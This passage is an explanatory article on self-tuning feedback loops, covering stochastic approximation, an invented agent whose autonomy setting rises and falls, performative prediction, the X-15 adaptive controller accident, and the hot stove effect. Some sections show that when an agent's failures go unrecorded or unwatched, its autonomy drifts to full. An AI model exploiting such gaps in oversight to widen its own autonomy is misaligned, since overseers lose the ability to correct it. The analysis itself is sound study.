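# Feedback loops in self-tuning agents: when they settle and when they drift to extreme settings

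## How an agent that adjusts its own settings can settle, oscillate or reach a limit

A self-tuning agent is a person, animal, machine or program that changes how it behaves according to the results of its earlier behaviour. For example, an autopilot may alter how strongly it responds to an error in the aircraft's pitch. A forager may stop visiting a patch where it once went hungry. A program that learns by trial and error may change how often it tries something new, and a coding assistant may ask its user for permission less often after the user has approved a run of its actions.

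A setting is a behavioural parameter that the agent adjusts, such as its caution, its exploration rate, or its autonomy, which here means the share of actions it takes without asking a person first. An update rule is the formula or procedure that turns a recorded outcome into a change in the setting. In a self-tuning loop, the setting shapes the agent's behaviour, the behaviour produces outcomes, and the update rule uses the recorded outcomes to change the setting.

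Designers usually hope that such a loop will settle near a moderate setting. Some loops do, but others oscillate, and others move to one end of the permitted range and stay there, which engineers call saturation. Saturation can be harmless, since an agent that almost never fails may as well have full autonomy. It is harmful when the end of the range is a degenerate setting, one at which the agent has lost a capacity it needs. For example, an agent so cautious that it never acts produces no new outcomes for its update rule to use in adjusting the setting.

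### Acting is fast, adjusting is slow

Control engineers draw a self-tuning system as two loops, one inside the other. *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, shows an inner feedback loop in which a controller steers a machine, and an outer parameter adjustment loop that changes the controller's settings. The outer loop usually runs much more slowly than the inner one. An agent may take hundreds of actions while its setting moves by a tenth of its range.

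That gap in speed simplifies the mathematics. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) gives the standard argument for a fast quantity x and a slow quantity y. Because y hardly moves while x settles, one can treat y as a constant and find the value λ(y) where x would settle. On the slow timescale, x is always close to λ(y), so y changes at a rate g(λ(y), y), which depends on y alone. For a self-tuning agent, one can therefore work out how the agent performs at each fixed setting, then determine which way that performance pushes the setting.

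The shortcut works only if the fast process has a single state it settles into at each setting. If it has several, Borkar shows that the slow equation gives a set of possible directions of change instead of one. An agent that can perform well or badly at the same setting, depending on its recent history, would be an example.

### An agent whose autonomy goes up and down

In this example, an agent has an autonomy setting a that ranges from 0 (it always asks) to 1 (it never asks). The setting rises by u after each recorded success and falls by d after each recorded failure. If a step would take it past 0 or 1, it stops at that limit. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

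Let s be the share of actions that succeed. The average change per action is then

u·s − d·(1 − s) = (u + d)·(s − s*), where s* = d/(u + d).

Autonomy tends to rise when the success rate is above s* and fall when it is below. With u = 0.01 and d = 0.04, one failure cancels four successes, so s* is 0.8. Suppose the agent's success rate falls as its autonomy a grows, because it takes on harder cases without help, and is equal to 0.95 − 0.3a. A fixed point is a setting at which the expected change is zero. The only one here is a = 0.5, where the success rate is 0.8.

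An autonomy setting of 0.5 is also stable, meaning that small departures from it shrink. Substituting the success rate into the formula gives an average change of −0.015·(a − 0.5) per action, so each action removes on average 1.5% of the remaining distance. An agent that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.3 after about 46 actions and 0.4 after another 46. The setting returns to 0.5 because the success rate falls as autonomy rises. Above 0.5, the agent fails more often, which lowers its autonomy, and below 0.5 it succeeds more often, which raises it.

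The success rate at the balance point depends only on the two step sizes. Steps of 0.01 after a success and 0.04 after a failure produce a failure rate of one in five, whether or not the designer intended it. The difficulty of the work affects only how much autonomy the agent has at that point. Some designers deliberately use this property in a target-rate rule, which adjusts an agent's caution until its losses reach a chosen rate.

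Psychologists have long relied on the same balance. *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method* (Kaernbach, 1991) gives a rule for finding the signal level at which a listener answers correctly 75% of the time. The rule lowers the level by one step after a correct answer and raises it by three after a wrong one, so the steps cancel on average when 75% of answers are correct. Unlike most self-tuning agents, the experimenter knows that people do worse on fainter signals, so the slope has the right sign for the level to settle, and can mark every answer.

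Some proposals for software agents also use rules of this general type. *The Dynamic Verifiable Multi-Agent Human Agentic Loyalty Loop (DVM-HALL) Model* (2026) describes agents that shop on a person's behalf. A delegation coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent's valuation of a brand counts relative to the person's own, and it changes after each task depending on trust and outcomes.

Some evidence suggests that unequal steps also describe real behaviour. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models cut their checking of a proven teammate by roughly 60 to 85%, a single failure raised it again, and trust returned more slowly than it had formed. This only partly matches a rule with d larger than u, because failures that came in a cluster did more lasting harm than the same number spread out. Under the up-and-down rule, five failures lower the setting by 5d however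 they are spaced, unless it reaches a limit.

### Why the average path is a fair guide

A real agent never follows the average. Its autonomy goes up by 0.01 or down by 0.04, and at a = 0.5 it does one or the other by chance. The justification for studying the average anyway comes from stochastic approximation, a branch of mathematics that Robbins and Monro began in 1951. Their problem was to find where an unknown function h equals zero when every measurement of h contains random error. Borkar (2008), in *Stochastic Approximation*, writes their scheme in a form that, with η for the step size, reads

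new x = old x + η·[h(old x) + noise].

Without the noise and with very small steps, this is the standard way to solve the differential equation dx/dt = h(x) numerically. The random scheme therefore approximately follows a smooth solution of that equation, with noise added. In the autonomy example, the equation is da/dt = −0.015·(a − 0.5), where t counts actions.

Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, made this precise for a class of algorithms that includes self-tuning loops, because he allowed the observations to depend on the algorithm's own earlier outputs. Informally, the setting barely moves over a short stretch, so the observations look much as they would if it were fixed. Over that stretch, the random parts of the changes largely cancel, while the average parts add up to a small step along the differential equation.

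Ljung then proved, under technical conditions, that if the path keeps returning to a region from which the equation leads to a stable point, the algorithm converges to that point. Ljung also proved that if the noise pushes in every direction, the algorithm can converge only to stable points. The noise condition is needed because, without noise, a path that started exactly on an unstable point could stay there forever.

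These results assume that the steps shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Otherwise the path might stall before it arrives. In Borkar's account, the sum of their squares must also be finite so that the accumulated noise dies away. The agent in the example has fixed steps, which an agent needs to keep up with a changing environment. Ljung left that case aside, though he expected his analysis to have some bearing on it. In the textbook treatment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which covers it, the differential equation describes the whole path if the constant step is small enough.

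With a constant step, however, the setting never stops moving. Classically, its values end up scattered around the fixed point in a bell curve whose width is proportional to the square root of the step. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) quantifies how accurate this description is for steps of ordinary size. For the up-and-down agent, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so autonomy is between 0.38 and 0.62 roughly two thirds of the time. Cutting both steps to a quarter halves the standard deviation to about 0.06, but it also makes the loop four times slower, so a departure from the fixed point takes about 185 actions to shrink by half.

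Kaernbach found the same trade-off in simulations of 10,000 test runs per condition. Steps that were too small left short runs far from the threshold, and steps that were too large made long runs wander.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The favorable result at a = 0.5 depends on the two step sizes, a complete record, a success rate that falls as autonomy rises, and small, prompt corrections. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own.

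If both steps are 0.01, successes and failures count equally and s* drops to 0.5. The agent's success rate is 0.65 even at full autonomy, so autonomy does not tend to fall at any permitted setting; the balance point would be a = 1.5, which is out of range. Starting from a = 0.5, the average path reaches the upper limit in about 115 actions. The agent then fails 35 times in 100, and autonomy stays within a step or two of 1.

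With the original steps and half of the failures unnoticed, the result depends on what the agent records. If it logs a missed failure as a success, as a program might when nobody complains, the recorded success rate is (1 + s)/2. This equals 0.8 when the true rate is 0.6, but the true rate would fall to 0.6 only at a = 1.17, which is outside the range. Autonomy therefore again rises on average to its limit of 1, where the recorded success rate is 82.5% and the true rate is 65%. The upward tendency is weak there, and individual failures will keep lowering autonomy slightly before it climbs back.

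If missed failures leave no record, the setting balances where the true success rate is two thirds, which corresponds to a = 0.94. This fixed point is inside the range, but so close to the end that ordinary fluctuation will repeatedly carry the setting to the limit. Either way, imperfect reporting has nearly doubled the agent's autonomy without any change in its competence.

Changing the slope can make the fixed point unstable. Suppose recorded success rises with autonomy, as 0.7 + 0.2a. The agent might improve with practice, or fewer people might be watching when it acts alone, so that fewer of its failures are recorded. The second case is a form of selective feedback, in which the setting determines which outcomes the agent sees. Learners that give up risky options after a bad experience face another form of it. The recorded rate still equals 0.8 at a = 0.5, but the average change is now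 +0.01·(a − 0.5), so departures from the fixed point grow. The average path ends at 1 from any start above 0.5 and at 0 from any start below it.

Chance matters a good deal here because the push near the middle is weak compared with single steps of 0.04. Two identical agents doing identical work can end up at opposite extremes. By a rough calculation, an agent that starts at 0.6 has about a three in four chance of reaching full autonomy before it reaches zero.

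Borkar gives an older example of the same mechanism, which the economist W. Brian Arthur used to model competing technologies. Red or black balls are added to an urn one at a time, and the chance that the next ball is red is a function p of the share x that is already red. The share follows dx/dt = p(x) − x. A fixed point is stable if the slope of p there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. If the leading colour's chance of being added next is higher than its current share, its lead tends to grow, so the middle fixed point is unstable and the urn ends up nearly all red or nearly all black. Arthur's cases included the victory of VHS over Betamax in video recording, and the winner need not be the better product.

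Each new ball changes the urn's proportions less than the one before, so the lock-in becomes harder to reverse over time. Constant step sizes leave some chance of escape. For one class of constant-step rules, Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) proved in *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size Whose Average Is Cooperative* that long-run behaviour concentrates on the stable points as the step size is set closer to zero.

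The setting can also drift at random, with no pull in either direction. This happens if the agent succeeds 80% of the time whatever its autonomy, because the expected change is then zero everywhere. Starting from 0.5, the setting takes about 625 actions on average to reach one end or the other. Unlike a saturated setting, it does not stay there, but anyone who checked the agent at that point would find it at an extreme and might look for a cause other than chance.

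None of these variants oscillates regularly, and Borkar explains why in discussing the urn. A smooth path along a line can reverse only at a point where the change is zero, and it would stop there. A loop with one setting therefore needs large steps or delay to oscillate.

The original agent can end up taking large steps by accident if it holds its autonomy fixed for a batch of actions, adds up all the changes, and applies them together. With a batch of 20, each update removes 30% of the departure from 0.5. With a batch of 100, it removes 150%, so the agent overshoots 0.5 and approaches it from alternating sides. Above 133, the overshoot is larger than the original error. With batches of 200, an agent that starts at 0.6 goes on average to 0.3, then 0.9, then 0, and after that it alternates between 1 and 0. The balance point and the slope that made it stable before are unchanged, but the agent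 now makes a very large correction based on outcomes from a setting it is about to leave. Late failure reports cause trouble for the same reason.

### Models retrained on data they influence

Organisations normally maintain a predictive model through batch updating, in which they use the model for a while, collect new data, and train it again. If people act on the predictions, the new data depend on the old model, and retraining becomes a self-tuning loop whose setting is a vector of numbers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this loop settles in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

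Write θ for the model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Retraining picks the next model as the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the present model produced:

next θ = the θ′ that minimises the average of loss(z, θ′) over data z drawn from D(θ).

A model that this step leaves unchanged is performatively stable, which is the authors' name for a fixed point. Their theorem uses three quantities:

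- ε, the sensitivity of the data. If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The measure of difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ, the strength of the loss function's curvature. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so the data pin that model down firmly.
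- β, the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss changes by at most β per unit change in the model or in a data point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, closing at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each round. This condition means that the data must respond weakly to the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model.

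"Performative Prediction" illustrates the loop with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Under squared loss, each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 (values chosen here for illustration), retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

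The same paper also shows that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 0 when θ is at least ½ and always 1 when it is less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much like the agent with batches of 200. No stable point exists, because the data change abruptly at ½. A loss with no curvature can also cause endless alternation, however small ε is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the work that followed, states the theorem with the same three conditions and the same warning that convergence is not guaranteed if any of them fails.

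One remedy, similar to taking shorter steps, is to move only part of the way towards the new best model. Perdomo and colleagues show that this also converges, under a somewhat stricter limit on ε. Another, similar to having a longer memory, is to retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this converges for a wider class of problems.

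The theorem assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever it is used. This assumption can fail when an agent works with people. For example, a user who grows tired of checking the agent's work may approve something she would have rejected a few months earlier.

Even when retraining converges, the stable point may not be a good one. In the coin example, retraining stops at 0.25, but the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33. That model does better because it pushes outcomes towards its predictions. Retraining ignores this effect because it treats the latest data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two kinds of solution by a quantity proportional to ε/γ, so the solutions are close when feedback is weak, but the bound allows a wide gap when feedback is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem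 in which retraining reliably converges to the point with the highest loss of all, for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

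## Aircraft controllers that adjusted their own gain

Engineers were building self-tuning loops into aircraft by the late 1950s. These loops adjusted the gain, which is how strongly a controller reacts to an error. A pitch damper with a gain of 0.5, for example, moves the tail surfaces by half a degree for every degree per second of unwanted pitching. If the gain is too low, the nose keeps swinging. If it is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft oscillates.

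The right gain depends on the aircraft's speed and the density of the air, because one degree of tail deflection has a large effect in fast, dense air and almost none at the edge of space. The X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, could pass through both conditions in a flight of about 12 minutes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. Designers could set the gain from measured speed and altitude, but this required air sensors that worked throughout the flight and accurate aerodynamic data for the aircraft. A controller that found its own gain would not need those sensors or that data.

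### The MIT rule

One early method came from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces its main idea through all the later ones. The designer writes down a reference model, which is a formula for how the aircraft ought to respond. The error e is the actual response minus the model's response. If θ is the setting, the MIT rule is

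dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ.

Here γ sets the speed of adjustment, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error e would change if the setting θ rose slightly. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error.

In an invented example, the pilot requests a pitch rate of 4 degrees per second, and the aircraft delivers the gain times half the requested rate. At a gain of 1, it delivers 2 degrees per second, so e is −2. Raising the gain by 1 would add 2 to the response, so ∂e/∂θ is 2. With γ = 0.1 and one update per second, the gain changes by −0.1 × (−2) × 2 = +0.4. At the new gain of 1.4, the aircraft delivers 2.8 degrees per second and the error is −1.2. The next update adds 0.24, and with further updates the gain approaches 2, where the error is zero.

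Each update in this example leaves 60% of the previous error. If the pilot requests 12 degrees per second instead, each update reverses the error and makes it 2.6 times as large. When the rule runs continuously, lag in the aircraft's response can also make the error grow. A value of γ that is safe with a gentle pilot may therefore be unsafe with an abrupt one. The designer also has to estimate ∂e/∂θ, because it depends on the effectiveness, which is unknown. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, gives the rule's unpredictable failures as one reason he thinks practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

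### How the X-15 found its gain

The third X-15 carried a different design, the Honeywell MH-96. It raised the gain until the control system was just beginning to oscillate, and then held it there. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a conference paper of 2008, reconstruct the signal that drove the gain as

y = |filtered controller output| − k_set.

The filter passes only frequencies at which instability would appear, and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. This loop has a fixed point at the gain that produces a small, steady tremor. The fixed point is stable as long as raising the gain increases the recorded oscillation.

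The system flew 65 times from December 1961. Pilots liked it, especially during re-entry, when it damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s. But NASA found that the gain was away from its intended value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements registered as oscillation in the filter, so they drove the gain down. Noise once degraded the control so much that the pilot switched to manual thrusters.

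The gain could also go too high. Play in the mechanical linkages hid small oscillations, so the gain kept rising until a disturbance took up the slack and the controls shook. Similarly, the agent in the earlier example became too autonomous because its record left out some of its failures. Pilots usually did not notice these departures. The damping ratio (a measure of how quickly swings die out) of the fixed-gain aircraft varied but stayed above 0.3, which felt the same to pilots as the MH-96's constant 0.5.

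The consequences were more serious on two flights, when the pilot briefly lost control in roll. A large command overloaded the electronics and masked the faster signal that should have lowered the gain. The gain rose past the critical value, and the oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. After that, the oscillation sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so while pitch used all their movement, none was left for roll.

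### The accident of November 1967

Major Michael Adams took off in the third X-15 on 15 November 1967. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the order of events from the radio transcript because they had no recorded flight data. At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and Adams switched to backups. He then rocked the wings too far during a planned manoeuvre. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and at the peak of the flight, 266,000 feet, the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of the flight path. The drift resumed during the descent until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

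Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down in a dive at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that keeps itself going at a fixed size. As the air thickened, the tail surfaces became more effective and the gain needed to fall. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) reports that the oscillation kept the controller from reducing its pitch gain. According to NASA's 1971 report, the surfaces had no movement left, as on the two earlier flights, so the aircraft kept swinging until the loads exceeded its structural limits. It broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

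The controller is therefore most clearly responsible for the last part of the flight, when it took away the control Adams needed to pull out of the dive. By then he had already been through a spin, and the heading drift that led to it had several causes. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the investigators found that technical problems had added to Adams's workload and that vertigo had contributed. They also recommended a heading display for the control room on the ground. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and simulation, and attributes the accident to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures. According to its analysis, these failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and poor design of the link between pilot and machine made matters worse.

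Dydek and colleagues emphasise the control system more. In their simulation, the right-hand tail surface lost 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight, to represent the electrical disturbance. The aircraft drifted to a heading error of around 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and spun, and the gain showed a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that allows for the limits of the control surfaces, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same failure and completed the manoeuvre.

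This shows that a sudden loss of effectiveness could have caused much of what happened, and that a better update rule could have coped with it. It does not establish that the loss was 80%, or that it occurred at all. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It also used an automatic controller in place of the pilot, so it left out any effects of vertigo or misread instruments. The 2008 paper claims that modern controllers would have brought all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights home safely, which goes well beyond this evidence.

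*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### A proof of stability and a counterexample

The MH-96 had no proof of stability, and from 1970 on researchers looked for update rules that had one. A typical proof adds the squared error to the squared distance between the present settings and the ideal ones. The designer chooses an update rule under which this total cannot grow. Such rules usually change each setting at the rate −γ · w · e, where w is the signal that the setting multiplies.

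By about 1980, several groups had proofs of this kind. They all assumed that the designer knew the relative degree of the plant (the machine under control), which is roughly the number of stages of lag between an input and the output. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) objected that this assumption never holds for a physical machine, because every model leaves out some fast motion.

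In their example, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time. This plant responds to a constant input by settling, over a few seconds, at twice its value. The real plant has an additional fast and well-damped lag:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The controller has two adjustable settings, k and K, and computes its input to the plant as k·r − K·y, where r is the command, y is the measured output and K is the feedback gain. In the designer's model, the loop is stable for any positive K. A standard stability calculation shows that with the real plant, the loop becomes unstable when K exceeds about 17. The simulations started at K = 0.65.

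| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, but K drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | the same, over a longer time |

At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant lags by half a cycle, so a correction arrives after the error has changed sign and makes the error larger. A designer can avoid this by keeping the commands below that frequency. Drift is harder to prevent because a disturbance of any frequency can cause it.

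The last run is simple enough to work out by hand. The command is zero, so the whole measured output counts as error. While K changes slowly, that error is about 3/(1 + 2K). The update rule multiplies the error by the output, which here is the same quantity, so with γ = 1

dK/dt = e² = 9/(1 + 2K)².

A square is never negative, so K can only rise, and it has no finite fixed point. As K rises to 17, the error falls from 1.3 to about 0.09. Someone watching only the output would see the controller improve steadily until it failed.

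By this calculation, K takes about 800 seconds to reach 17. Halving the disturbance quadruples the time, which agrees with Rohrs and colleagues' finding that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. Filtering out most of the disturbance therefore only postpones the failure.

### Drift and bursting under a constant command

Drift can also go unnoticed because the signals carry too little information. If the command in Rohrs's example stays at 2 and nothing disturbs the output, the steady-state output equals the command whenever k = K + 0.5. The pairs K = 1 and k = 1.5, K = 10 and k = 10.5, and K = 18 and k = 18.5 all give the same steady-state output, so the error does not indicate which pair is in use. But the third pair is unstable on the real plant.

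A small disturbance can push the settings along this line for a long time while the output hardly changes. When the settings reach the unstable part, the system starts to oscillate. Engineers call this behaviour bursting, and the control theorist Brian Anderson analysed it in 1985. In many adaptive systems the burst ends by itself, because the oscillation carries enough information for the update rule to find good settings again. The system then settles and the drift restarts.

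A long calm record is thus weak evidence that such a controller is well tuned. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) showed that the problem extends beyond one badly chosen rule. He derived a lower bound on the worst-case error for a wide class of algorithms that estimate a system's parameters, when perturbations are present and the signals carry too little information.

### Four remedies and what they cost

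The standard remedies each change either the update rule or the signals. Their effects are easiest to compare in the run with a constant disturbance of 3, where the plain rule is dK/dt = e² and K must stay below 17.

A dead zone stops the adjustment when the error is small:

dK/dt = e² if |e| > e₀, and 0 otherwise.

With e₀ = 0.3, the gain stops at 4.5, where the error has fallen to 0.3. The drawback is that the controller never corrects errors smaller than this. The designer also needs to know how large the disturbance can be. If the disturbance were 12 instead of 3, the error would still be above 0.3 when K reached 17, so the dead zone would act too late. A wider dead zone protects against larger disturbances but leaves larger errors.

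Projection keeps the setting within a range that the designer has chosen in advance:

dK/dt = e² if K < K_max, and 0 if K = K_max.

The rule blocks only steps that would take the setting out of range, so it can still move back from a limit. With K_max = 10, the gain reaches the limit after about 170 seconds and stays there, saturated but at a safe value. Projection has little downside when the limits are right, but choosing them requires knowledge of the real plant. A designer who trusted the simple model would see no reason to stop at 10 or even at 100. Limits that are too tight can exclude the setting the plant needs.

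Leakage, also called sigma-modification, continually pulls the setting towards a default value K₀:

dK/dt = e² − σ·(K − K₀).

With K₀ = 0.65 and σ = 0.05, the upward push and the leak balance at K ≈ 3.5. This fixed point is stable because a higher gain weakens the push and strengthens the leak. The designer needs no exact bound on the disturbance, although a constant disturbance above about 32 would still carry K past 17. The drawback is that if the plant needs a gain of 5, the leak pulls the setting away from it. When the error is zero, the setting loses half of its distance from the default every 14 seconds. Leakage also does not always prevent bursting. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* includes among its examples a journal article on bursts in simple adaptive systems that already have leakage.

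Persistent excitation changes the signals instead of the rule. It requires that they keep varying enough to distinguish all the settings. If w is the list of signals that the settings multiply, the condition is that for some fixed length of time T and some α > 0,

∫ w·wᵀ dt ≥ α·I

over every interval of length T, where I is the identity matrix. In words, the signals must have at least a minimum amount of energy in every direction in which the settings could drift. A constant command fails this test when two settings need tuning, since it gives only one equation for two unknowns. A sine wave gives two, because the controller can compare both the size and the timing of the response.

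The drawback is that the machine must be shaken continually. The X-15's constant small tremor was in effect a probing signal that did this. Rohrs and colleagues thought that probing might be the only way to counteract drift from a sinusoidal disturbance, but that the signal must outweigh the disturbance and stay at low frequencies, where the designer's model is accurate. Their own destabilising commands passed the usual test for sufficient excitation.

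### How the theorists answered

The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström directly after Rohrs and colleagues' article. He accepted the simulations but disagreed about the cause. Rohrs and colleagues had traced the failures to parts of the update mechanism whose output can grow without limit, and concluded that existing algorithms were unsafe on real machines. Åström attributed the failures to the constant command, which determines only one setting. The controller was adjusting two, so they drifted. He argued that the fast lag would do no harm if the command were a sufficiently large and slow sine wave.

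He recognised that an engineer may be unable to choose the command. The controller can then monitor how informative its signals are and, when they are poor, either add a perturbation or switch off adaptation. He noted that practical systems already did this under the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data."

The two accounts are compatible in the constant-command runs, where weak signals leave one direction in the settings undetermined and the disturbance pushes the settings along it. Åström's account better explains why some commands are safe. But Rohrs and colleagues were right that the published stability proofs did not cover the machines people would use the algorithms on, and in their final version they warn that even with good excitation the tolerable disturbance may be extremely small. The dispute ended with Rohrs, Stein and Åström working on the problem together in *A Practical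 Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

Other theorists replaced the assumption of a perfect model with conditions on how fast the settings change and on the frequencies of the signals. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) proved a criterion for settings that change much more slowly than the plant. The averaging argument relies on the same difference in speed. Roughly, the settings are stable if enough of the signals' power is at frequencies where the plant responds nearly in step with its input.

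Later guarantees assume less about the plant's exact behaviour and more about its limits. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth form of projection makes an adaptive controller robust to unmodelled dynamics in linear plants whose behaviour does not change over time and whose internal states the controller can measure. The controller that Dydek and colleagues designed for the X-15 needs information about how far the control surfaces can move, but not about how much effectiveness a surface has lost. It uses the movement limits to calculate how much of the error comes from a surface that can move no further, and it leaves that part out when it adjusts its settings because no change of setting could remove it.

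## Learners that give up risky options after bad outcomes

An agent that chooses between options may see only the results of the options it picks, which is called selective feedback. For example, a diner who never returns to a restaurant after one bad meal will not learn whether the cook was having an off night. The setting that determines which results the agent sees is its readiness to choose an option, whereas an aircraft controller receives new error measurements whatever its gain.

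Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argued that any process that repeats successful actions becomes biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if the learner doesn't dislike risk or novelty. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, explains the bias as a difference in how errors get corrected. Learners keep choosing an option they overrate and soon discover the mistake, but they stop choosing one they underrate, so that mistake lasts.

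### An unlucky start

Suppose a safe option always pays 1 and a risky option pays 0 or 2 with equal chance. The learner begins with the risky option and keeps choosing it while its average payoff so far is at least 1. If the average drops below 1, the learner switches to the safe option for good.

This rule is equivalent to keeping a count that goes up by one after each payoff of 2 and down by one after each payoff of 0. The average payoff is at least 1 as long as the count is at or above its starting point, so the learner leaves the first time the count falls below it.

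Half of all learners leave the risky option after one trial. Another eighth receive 2, then 0, then 0, and leave after the third trial, which brings the total to 62.5%. The share reaches 69% by the fifth trial and 92% by the hundredth.

In the end, every learner leaves. Let q be the probability that the count ever falls one step below its present level. Half of the time this happens at once. The other half of the time the count first rises by one, and it must then fall by two, which has probability q². So

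q = ½ + ½q²,

and the only solution is q = 1.

Half of the learners give up the risky option with an estimate of 0, although it is worth 1, and another eighth give it up with an estimate of two thirds. None give it up with an estimate that is too high. An observer would see nearly all of them choose the safe option and might conclude that they disliked risk, although their rule does not refer to risk.

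Here the switch doesn't lower their average payoff, because both options are worth 1. If the good outcome instead has a probability of 0.6, the risky option is worth 1.2 and the equation becomes q = 0.4 + 0.6q², with solutions 1 and ⅔. The smaller solution applies because the count now tends to rise, and some learners never fall below their starting point. Two thirds of learners still abandon the better option permanently, so the long-run payoff averaged over all learners is 1.07 per trial instead of 1.2.

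This learner stays at the limit once it gets there, unlike the earlier agent that succeeded 80% of the time at any setting.

Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when adaptation is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. For example, if learners make ten trials before first applying the rule, the share that abandons the option worth 1.2 falls from 67% to 41%. But Denrell and March also point out that such learners persist longer with poor options. If the good outcome has a probability of only 0.4, the original learners leave after 5 trials on average, and those that make ten trials first leave after about 14.

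### Skewed gambles and forgone payoffs

The keep-or-leave rule is crude, but better learners can have the same problem. In 2007, Denrell showed mathematically that even a learner who follows an optimal policy and cares only about average payoffs can come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble of equal value. An optimal learner stops trying an option that looks poor when another trial would sacrifice more payoff than the information is likely to be worth, so some learners stop only because they were unlucky.

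The same theory allows for learned risk seeking when the gamble is negatively skewed, meaning that it usually pays slightly more than the safe option and occasionally pays much less. Suppose the gamble pays 1.1 ten times out of eleven and 0 otherwise, so its average payoff is again 1. After five trials, 62% of learners have seen only good outcomes and prefer the gamble. Most learners look like risk seekers for the first seven trials, although under the keep-or-leave rule they all eventually abandon the gamble.

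People show a similar pattern in experiments. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read this description choose the certain loss, while most who learn about the options by trying them choose the gamble, which is slightly worse on average.

Selective feedback is probably not the main reason for this difference. When people choose between a safe and a risky option and learn only from choices that count, their choice rates differ on average by 22.7 percentage points from the rates when the options are described to them. The difference is still 18.7 points when people can try both options for free before they choose. Small samples often miss a rare event even when nobody has a reason to avoid the option.

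Experimenters can remove selective feedback by also showing people the forgone payoff, which is what the other option would have paid. Hertwig and Wulff call this full feedback, and they use partial feedback for designs that show only the chosen option's payoff. In the worked example with a probability of 0.6, full feedback would mean that the count kept changing after the learner switched to the safe option. If the learner could return to the risky option whenever its average recovered, every learner would end up with the better option. Denrell's 2007 theory likewise implies that people take more risks when they can see forgone payoffs, as several experiments had found.

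### Sampling less instead of not at all

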